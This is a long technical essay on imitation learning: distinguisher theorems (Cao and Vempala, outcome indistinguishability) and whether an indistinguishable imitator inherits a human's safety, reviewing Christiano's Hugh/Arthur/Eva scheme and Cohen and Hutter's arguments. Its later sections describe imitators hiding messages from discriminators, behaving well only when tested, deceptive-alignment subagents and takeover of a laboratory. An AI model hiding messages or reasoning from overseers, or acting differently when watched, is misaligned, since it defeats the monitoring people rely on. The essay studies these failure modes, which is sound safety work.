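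In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that a test that distinguishes a source of bits from true randomness can be turned into a better-than-chance predictor of the source's next bit. David Alvarez-Melis, Vikas Garg and Adam Kalai connected log loss to tests of one token at a time in *Are GANs Overkill for NLP?* (2022). Cao and Vempala extended the connection to tests of several tokens at once.

### A test of the next k tokens

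Cao and Vempala call their discriminators distinguishers. A next-k-token distinguisher d receives a position in a text, everything before that position (the prefix) and the next k tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. The prefix always comes from the demonstrator's text. The k tokens come either from the same text or from the model, which continues the prefix by itself. The distinguisher's advantage is

a = average of [ Pr(d = 1 on the model's continuation) − Pr(d = 1 on the real one) ]

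where the average runs over the demonstrator's texts and over all positions in them. Suppose d outputs 1 when the k tokens contain an arithmetical mistake. If that happens after 1% of prefixes in the demonstrator's text and 6% in the model's continuations, the advantage is 0.05. A negative advantage becomes positive if d swaps its outputs.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text one token at a time and store their memory in some of their nodes. The developer chooses the window k, the largest acceptable advantage ε, and the distinguishers' limits of ℓ nodes and τ steps of computation. The developer picks a model size at random from a certain range and trains one model of that size and one of the next size up, each to the lowest possible log loss. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k) per token from the smaller model to the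 larger, the developer keeps the smaller one. Otherwise the developer repeats the comparison at larger sizes until it does.

By Theorem 1, no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above ε against the resulting model. With probability at least 0.9, the developer needs to train only two models. For a small fixed vocabulary, the model satisfies

size = O( k²·(ℓ + k) / ε⁴ )

computation = τ · (k·2^k)^O(k/ε²)

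The size is polynomial in k, ℓ and 1/ε, and a second theorem gives a polynomial bound on the number of bits each node must store. Neither bound depends on the length of the documents. But the computation is exponential.

The constants in the proof are far from practical. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a window of ten tokens, ε = 0.1 and distinguishers of up to 1,000 nodes, the procedure requires a model with between about 130 billion and 19 trillion nodes, and allows it more than 10^13,000 steps of computation.

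### Turning a distinguisher into a better model

Suppose a clerk's log consists of two-token entries, half of them "valid pay" and half "invalid hold". A model with no memory of the previous token gets the frequency of each token right but chooses the two tokens independently, so half of its entries are mismatches ("valid hold" or "invalid pay"). The clerk never writes a mismatch, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 for mismatches has an advantage of ½.

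To improve the model, multiply its probability for every entry that the distinguisher flags by e^(−a), here e^(−½) or 0.607, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

| Entry | Clerk | Old model | Multiplied by | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid pay | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.311 |
| invalid hold | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.311 |
| valid hold | 0 | 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.189 |
| invalid pay | 0 | 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.189 |

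The new model gives the clerk's real entries higher probability, so the log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.584 per token. The distinguisher's advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.38, and ten such steps bring it below 0.1. The new model still generates one token at a time. It starts with "valid" half the time and then follows it with "pay" 62% of the time. This requires storing the first token, so the new model needs a few more nodes than the old one.

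In a longer text, the windows of k tokens overlap, and nobody can reweight them all at once. Cao and Vempala therefore sort the windows into k groups according to where they start, so that the windows within a group do not overlap, and reweight the group on which the distinguisher does best. In a text of n tokens, that group has at least n/(2k) windows, and each lowers the KL divergence by at least a²/2 on average. The loss per token therefore falls by at least

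a² / (4k)

In the clerk's log this guarantees a fall of 0.031. The actual fall was 0.110.

The reweighting also explains the two bounds in the theorem. To find the new probability of a token, the network has to run the old model and the distinguisher on every continuation of k tokens. It can try them one after another with the same nodes, which saves space but multiplies the computation by more than k·2^k at each step. For workspace, Cao and Vempala copy only the nodes that hold the old network's memory, so the size grows with the square of the number of steps instead of doubling at each step, as it would if they copied the whole network. About k/ε² steps may be necessary, which puts k²/ε⁴ in the size and k/ε² in the exponent of the computation.

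### Why a plateau rules out every distinguisher

The developer doesn't have to find a distinguisher or carry out the reweighting. Let g be the amount by which the best network of the next size would beat the trained model's loss per token. If some distinguisher had an advantage of a, the reweighted model would fit within the next size, so g would be at least a²/(4k). Turned around, this gives

a ≤ 2·√(k·g)

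for every distinguisher within the limits, including those that nobody has thought of. For k = 10, a g of 0.00025 guarantees an advantage of at most 0.1.

Such plateaus must be common. With a two-token vocabulary, a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of log 2 per token, and no loss can be below zero. The loss can therefore fall by at least 0.00025 at no more than 2,773 sizes. The procedure picks its starting size from about 27,700 sizes, so it lands on a plateau at least 90% of the time.

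### A bound from the KL divergence

An appendix to the same paper gives a bound that holds for next-k-token distinguishers of any size:

a ≤ √( k/(2n) · KL(P‖Q) )

Here P and Q are the demonstrator's and the model's distributions over whole texts of n tokens. After any given prefix, a distinguisher selects a set of continuations, so its advantage there is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of real and model continuations. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance in terms of the KL divergence between the same two distributions. The sum of these divergences over all positions is at most k times the KL divergence for the whole text, because each token lies in at most k windows.

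For texts of 1,000 tokens, a window of ten and a KL divergence of 2, the bound is √(0.005 × 2), or 0.1. A divergence of 2 means the loss is only 0.002 per token above its minimum. If the loss is 0.2 per token above its minimum, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

A developer can rarely use this bound directly, because the lowest possible loss is the demonstrator's entropy per token, which is usually unknown. A loss of 1.5 could come from a perfect model of unpredictable text or a poor model of predictable text. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by comparing the model with a slightly larger one, but it then covers only distinguishers up to a certain size.

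### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) judged predictions in the same way in an earlier paper, *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Their predictor gives each individual a probability, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. They draw an outcome for each patient from the predicted probability and compare these simulated outcomes with the real ones. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test in the class, the probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between the real and simulated outcomes.

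A predictor can pass every efficient test even if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose half of a group of patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can tell from their records which are which. A predictor that gives every patient a ½ probability of survival then passes every efficient test, although it is wrong by ½ about each of them.

Dwork and colleagues construct such predictors by repeated correction. They look for a test that succeeds, use it to adjust the predictor, and start again, which takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The size of the final predictor depends on how much the tests can see:

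| What a test receives | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|
| The patient's record and outcome | O(s/ε²) |
| Also the prediction for that patient | O(s/ε²) |
| Also answers to q queries about any patients | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's full code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the first three rows, s is the size of the tests. In the last row, d is the number of bits in a patient's record, and the tests may have any fixed polynomial size in d and the length of the code. None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real process is. Queries make the predictor much larger because each correction has to include a copy of the current predictor for every query the test makes, and these copies multiply from round to round.

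Much of this complexity seems unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues show that when tests can query the predictor, its complexity cannot in general be a fixed polynomial in the tests' complexity and 1/ε. Their proof assumes that no algorithm for counting cliques (groups of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another) is much faster than the known ones. They conclude that auditors of risk predictions, for example in courts, should at least be able to query the predictor, because queries allow much stronger tests.

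The distinguishers of Cao and Vempala receive the text but not the model's probabilities, so they correspond to the first row. In both cases, the required size grows in proportion to the size of the tests. Text is harder because a correction has to account for every continuation of k tokens, while a patient has only two possible outcomes.

A model can pass tests larger than itself. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, prove that for a fixed ε, every randomised yes-or-no function has an imitator of polynomial size that passes tests polynomially larger than the imitator. According to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), the construction for tests that read the predictor's code already implied this.

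### Comparison with adversarial training

| | Next-token training | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| What training optimises | Log loss on the demonstrator's text, which is equivalent to forward KL | The gap shown by a discriminator that trains alongside the imitator |
| Which tests the guarantee covers | All RNN distinguishers within the limits, on k tokens after a real prefix | All functions in the discriminator's class, on the imitator's own runs, if training found the best one |
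| If the model class cannot represent the demonstrator | The model spreads its probability over everything the demonstrator does, and over errors in between | The result depends on the objective, and the imitator may drop some behaviour to avoid errors |

Unlike adversarial training, next-token training gives a guarantee that does not depend on how well anyone trained a discriminator. Adversarial training has the advantage on long runs, because it tests what the imitator does after its own mistakes. With k = 100, the theorem covers the first 100 tokens a model writes after a real prefix. If the model continues to 1,000 tokens, the theorem does not cover the last 900, which follow text the model partly wrote itself. Setting k to 1,000 would cover them, but the bound on the model's size would grow a thousandfold if k is much larger than ℓ.

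Suppose the class of models is too small for the clerk's log because no model in it can remember the previous token. The model with the lowest log loss then chooses both tokens at random, so a quarter of its entries are "invalid pay", which breaks the clerk's rule. Reverse KL, which adversarial distillation lowers when its discriminator is perfect, is infinite for that model. It is lowest for a model that always writes "valid pay" or one that always writes "invalid hold", and each of these omits half of the clerk's behaviour. GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.216 for all three models, so it doesn't favour any of them.

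Adding nodes doesn't help a model that cannot use the previous token, so its log loss stops falling even though a simple distinguisher has an advantage of ½. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a class that also contains the reweighted model. A limit on computing time can also prevent a class from meeting this requirement. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that asks for the prime factors of 49990139543. A person writing such a text can choose the primes first and then multiply them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, every efficient model fails once the numbers are large enough. A small distinguisher could still detect the failure by multiplying the proposed factors and checking that they are prime. An adversarial discriminator could do the same, but penalising wrong answers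 wouldn't make factoring easier.

Cao and Vempala therefore think that the exponential computation is unavoidable for some texts. For others, they suggest that methods such as dynamic programming could replace the search through every continuation.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. With a window of ten tokens and a loss 0.01 per token above the best of the next size, the inequality a ≤ 2·√(k·g) allows a distinguisher an advantage of up to 0.63. The developer also can't observe g. If the larger network trains badly, the loss appears to have reached a plateau when it hasn't. In the example with two tokens, the next size up has less than 0.1% more nodes, so the developer would have to detect a tiny difference in loss between networks of almost the same size. The theorem also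 uses the loss on the demonstrator's true distribution, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many texts are enough to estimate that loss. Their proof is for RNNs, while most current language models are transformers.

A distinguisher that exceeds the limits may succeed easily. One with 2,000 nodes may detect a difference that no distinguisher with 1,000 nodes can, and one that reads 20 tokens may detect a contradiction that never fits within 10. A developer can raise the limits, but has to choose them before knowing which differences matter.

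The guarantee is also an average over prefixes from the demonstrator's text. Suppose a chatbot is trained to imitate a demonstrator that refuses certain requests, and the tokens of these refusals, together with the last few tokens of the requests, make up 0.5% of all positions. A chatbot that complied with every such request would give a distinguisher an advantage of at most about 0.005, which is below an ε of 0.01. The theorem places no limit on what the chatbot does with kinds of prompts that never occur in the demonstrator's text, including those that users design to get around its training.

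## The argument that an indistinguishable imitator is as safe as the human

Much of the interest in imitation among AI safety researchers comes from the hope that an imitator would copy a careful person's restraint without anyone having to list the harms to avoid. The argument for this runs:

1. The human would not do X.
2. If the imitator did X, a discriminator could tell the two apart.
3. After training, no discriminator can tell them apart, so the imitator does not do X.

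The reasoning is valid, and the bound for costs in F turns it into a number. If F contains the function that outputs 1 when X happens and 0 otherwise, then

Q(X) ≤ P(X) + d_F

If a human assistant would delete a shared archive without permission in one task in a million, and d_F is 0.001, the imitator might do it in about one in a thousand. The strength of the guarantee also depends on which functions are in F, what information they receive, and which situations the comparison includes.

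### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Paul Christiano used this argument in a training proposal in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He worried that an AI system might be able to manipulate people before it could imitate them. Ordinary adversarial training gives such a system little guidance, because the discriminator can always tell its output from the human's. Christiano proposes having the human do the task in a way that is easy to copy.

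The proposal has three participants: a human called Hugh, an AI system called Arthur, and an AI evaluator called Eva. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva classifies each output as Hugh's or Arthur's. Arthur's reward depends only on passing for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

This works only if Hugh and Arthur can both do the task in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, each can move but neither can pass for the other. Eva is assumed to be able to tell success from failure. So if Arthur keeps failing, Eva can tell him from Hugh, and training is stuck because neither can learn any of the methods Eva associates with the other.

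Christiano gives two reasons to expect safety. The first is that training does not reward Arthur for effects on the outside world, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely. The second is the indistinguishability argument. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, she can treat them as a sign that Arthur is acting. Arthur then has an incentive to avoid them, and the developer can also block any action that Eva attributes to Arthur.

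Hugh's part in the game could weaken the first premise. Suppose Hugh is a pharmacist who phones the doctor about unusual prescriptions, and Arthur has no phone. Phoning identifies Hugh as the human, so he has a reason to stop unless the task explicitly includes it. If he stopped, Arthur would be copying a less careful Hugh.

Christiano would have Arthur act alone most of the time once it is in use. Some decisions, chosen at random or because another system flags a possible error, go to Hugh before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh writes his own answer without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. If 1% of decisions go to Hugh at random and Arthur acts harmfully once in 10,000 decisions, a million decisions include about 100 harmful actions, and random selection sends about one of them to Hugh and Eva. Catching more of them depends on the system that flags errors.

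Eva's judgement can fail in several ways, as can that of any other discriminator:

| Deviation | Why a discriminator may miss it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are grammatical but wrong | It can judge grammar but not content | A discriminator with more knowledge |
| A supposedly original story copies an old one | It has never received the old story | A list of the imitator's sources |
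| A picture carries a hidden message | No function in its class can find the message | The imitator's internal computation |
| Consultations come at the wrong times, as with the demonstrator who consults every tenth step | It receives one step at a time | Whole runs |
| The imitator behaves well only when it detects a test | It receives actions, not the reasons for them | The internal computation, if someone can interpret it |
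| Harm occurs in situations that training never included | It has no examples of them | Tests that create such situations |
| Harm occurs once in ten million tasks | Training probably contains no example | Tests that make the harm more likely |

### Changes that are easier to make than to find

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares ways to train a system that answers questions as a person would. An adversarial discriminator has the advantage that it can detect outright failure. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the discriminator can tell them apart just by checking the solutions. But the imitator might differ from people in important ways that are hard to detect. For example, people asked for photographs of cat drawings would supply ordinary photographs, while the imitator might supply ones with hidden messages that the discriminator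 can't find.

A weak discriminator can miss even obvious differences. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the discriminator understands grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. This problem should shrink as discriminators improve.

Hidden differences may remain even when the discriminator is more intelligent than the imitator. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system trained to write original novels. It could reword an existing novel enough to defeat a text search. A human reader far more intelligent than the system might still not notice, although the copying would be obvious with the two books side by side. Messages can also be hidden so well that an overseer has no effective way to find them, however intelligent it is.

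A discriminator has to allow for every important way an imitator might change its output, even though the imitator needs only one. In the extreme case given by the theorem on pseudorandom generators, the imitator fools discriminators much larger than itself. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a sufficiently clever discriminator would notice every important difference.

How much a hidden message matters depends on who can read it. Another copy of the same system might be able to decode and act on it. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting where the outputs go, a precaution separate from imitation.

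### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

Suppose somebody watches two AI assistants throughout training, and neither ever switches off the computer's activity log. One has learned the human administrator's habit of leaving it on. The other would switch it off whenever nobody was watching. Their recorded behaviour is identical, so d_F between them is zero for every class of functions of that behaviour.

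One reply is to give the discriminator access to the imitator's internal states and make it at least as capable as the imitator. The argument is that recognising a plan should be no harder than inventing it, so if the imitator can devise a harmful plan, a discriminator that can inspect the plan should be able to recognise it as something the human wouldn't do.

Internal access would help the discriminator detect several of the hidden differences. It could find the novel that the imitator had copied and read the seed of a pseudorandom generator. But it would have to interpret what it found. A neural network's internal states are long lists of numbers, and access to them doesn't by itself reveal a plan.

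Adversarial training also needs the same kind of data from the imitator and the human, but the human has no internal states like the network's. A discriminator that received the network's activations for the imitator and nothing comparable for the human could identify the imitator every time, however well it behaved. To be useful, the discriminator would have to judge whether the imitator's reasoning was acceptable, and training it to tell human from machine doesn't teach it to do that.

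Taylor and colleagues discuss another approach suggested by Christiano, in which the system produces a report with each action to help its overseer. For a novel, the report could list the works it draws on. But nobody knows what form a report should take to expose an offence that nobody has thought of. The system must also have an incentive to report honestly even when doing so lowers the score for its action.

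### Harm that training never samples

The bound on Q(X), like the guarantee for next-token training, holds on average over the situations in which someone compares the human and the imitator, so it does not limit what the imitator does in a situation that never occurs in training.

Supporters of the argument can reply that obvious harm is easy to recognise even in a new situation. If an imitator used weapons to take over the laboratory that built it, even a simple discriminator could probably distinguish this from what the human would do. The reply seems right for obvious acts, but less so for gradual or subtle ways of gaining control.

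But being able to recognise an act doesn't prevent it. During training, the discriminator penalises only what the imitator does. If the imitator never has an opportunity to take over the laboratory, it is never penalised for doing so, even if the discriminator would have confidently penalised it. To prevent the act later, the developer must keep the discriminator running and let it block actions before they take effect, as Christiano proposed for Eva. The safety case then depends on how well the discriminator works in situations it wasn't trained on.

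Rare acts cause a similar problem even when the situation is common, as with the robot that never asks for help. An imitator that does something harmful once in ten million tasks has only about a 10% chance of doing it in a million training tasks. If people then use the imitator for 100 million tasks a day, the harm occurs about ten times a day.

Taylor and colleagues want much stronger guarantees than a comparison of averages can provide, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. If a single act could be catastrophic, even a very small d_F leaves a probability of catastrophe large enough to matter.

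In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) give a guarantee about unlikely events without using a discriminator. Their imitator learns while it acts and sometimes asks the demonstrator what to do, though the questions quickly become less frequent. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, they prove an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts.

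This bound addresses two of the weaknesses in the adversarial argument. It applies to what happens while the imitator is running, not to a fixed set of earlier tests, and it covers an event whether or not anyone recognises it. However, the demonstrator must remain available to answer questions, which GAIL doesn't require.

### Scoring by log probability

Arbital compares using a discriminator with an alternative called retrodiction. The imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question, and its score is the log probability of the answer the human actually gave. Ordinary next-token training works this way, and Arbital lists variational autoencoders as another example.

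The listed advantage of this method is that it has no problem with hidden messages. A simple case suggests why. Suppose only one in a million of the photographs a person might take would carry a particular message. An imitator that always sent the message would give zero probability to almost every real photograph, so its score would be minus infinity, even if the photographs it produced looked ordinary.

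But the protection is weaker for messages that the imitator sends occasionally. If it imitates the human perfectly 99% of the time and sends the message the other 1%, it loses only about 0.01 per photograph. The loss is finite because the imitator still gives every human photograph nearly its correct probability.

Arbital also lists two drawbacks, one of which is that a process may be easy to imitate but hard to turn into a model that provably gives the human's answers a high probability. Cao and Vempala's prime-factor prompt is an example, because the person writing the text never has to factor anything. Taylor and colleagues describe a related limit of variational autoencoders, which can imitate people efficiently only with "reversible" algorithms. An adversarial imitator can in principle use any algorithm.

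A low score is also hard to interpret, because unpredictable human answers lower it too. An adversarial discriminator, by contrast, doesn't need to know how predictable people are to check whether a Sudoku is solved.

Both methods can also spend effort matching unimportant details. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) proposes scoring rules that give more weight to the aspects of human behaviour that matter most, for example by matching selected averages. As with any list of costs, somebody has to identify those aspects first.

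### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed defence of imitation's safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they apply the indistinguishability argument to human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to distinguish from one. They expect an advanced imitator to imitate well, so they think anyone who predicts that it would cause extinction needs an especially careful argument.

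Their case concerns supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict human actions, but its first step is the same as in the adversarial argument. The difference between human behaviour and a takeover is certainly large enough for a discriminator to detect, but it might not appear before the takeover. An imitator might resemble people closely in every situation in its training data and behave differently when it first has the power to take over.

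The premise about people is also open to doubt, because no human has ever been able to control all of humanity, so there is no historical evidence of what a person with that ability would do. Most people probably would not choose extinction, which would kill them and their families, but it is less certain that they would give up the power. An accurate imitation of a person who suddenly had enormous power might seize control without causing extinction. That would still be bad, but Cohen and Hutter's claim does not cover it.

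Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that imitation could be dangerous. David Krueger raised one of them in 2019. As they restate it, "achieve this goal in the best way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might acquire the first rule from human examples. For many goals, the best way to ensure success could involve gaining control over people and resources.

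Suppose a human manager plans one week ahead, and every recorded decision would also make sense to someone who planned decades ahead. A learner could drop the one-week limit and still match all the recordings. The difference would appear only when a long-term plan called for something the manager would never do.

Cohen and Hutter answer that human behaviour doesn't look optimal in this sense. Even people who take great care over a task don't take over the world to make sure it succeeds, so the recordings contain plenty of evidence against such a planner. A model that acted like a human in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would also be more complicated than one that acted like a human throughout. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change to the model that would explain the data better.

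This argument is a strong reply to the idea that a finished imitator would plan without limits in ordinary situations. It is weaker against a planner whose limits differ only slightly from a human's, because the recordings may not distinguish the two. Neural networks also learn gradually, so a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the habits and restrictions of human planning. In between, it could be dangerous if it had enough power to act. Its poor imitation would be detectable then, but a developer would have to test for it before letting the network act.

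### Which parts of the dispute depend on a discriminator

Discriminators are relevant to the disagreement with Krueger only where the two kinds of planning lead to different recorded actions. In those cases, a good discriminator can help training remove the unlimited planner. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which rule is simpler or easier for the network to learn, and a better discriminator of actions can't settle that.

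The same is true of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a network contains a goal-directed part, or subagent, that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. By assumption, its behaviour in training is already good. Cohen and Hutter's objections are therefore about how networks learn:

- The subagent would need to believe that it lives in a world that continues after the current computation. Predicting human actions doesn't require that belief.
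- During training, the subagent does nothing except approve the output of another part of the network, which computes what a human would do. Something that always approved would work equally well, so training should gradually wear the subagent away.

Cohen and Hutter say the second objection isn't conclusive. It depends on the network's architecture, and it becomes more complicated if the two parts share weights. Access to the network's internals could provide evidence on these questions, but a discriminator that receives only actions could not.

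Their other replies don't depend much on discriminators either. One worry is that a network able to simulate human planning must contain a planner that could take over. They answer that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. Another worry is that an imitator might continue a story in which an AI takes over the world. They answer that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work. The remaining two arguments concern what a part of the imitator would believe about the effects of its choices, and whether a learner might explain its data as a broadcast by other intelligent beings. Both depend largely on which explanations are simplest.

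Part of this defence may not apply to adversarial imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider much more dangerous. But GAIL's imitator is a reinforcement learning agent. It is rewarded for being human-like, which removes one of their main concerns, but it still learns to choose actions for their later effects. They also note that the original argument for deceptive alignment used examples from reinforcement learning, and they object to applying it to supervised imitators. That objection is weaker for an imitator trained with policy gradients. This is less of a problem for Christiano's version, because Arthur chooses each action only for its expected payoff in the current round.

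A safety case for pure imitation does not apply directly to today's chatbots. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. It shows that this penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour when the predictive model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy. For example, a trusted person might never take some harmful action, while a model that is uncertain about the person gives it a probability of 0.001. The penalty for always taking that action would be infinite if it were calculated from the person's own probabilities. Calculated from the model's, it is only 6.9, and a large enough reward would outweigh it.
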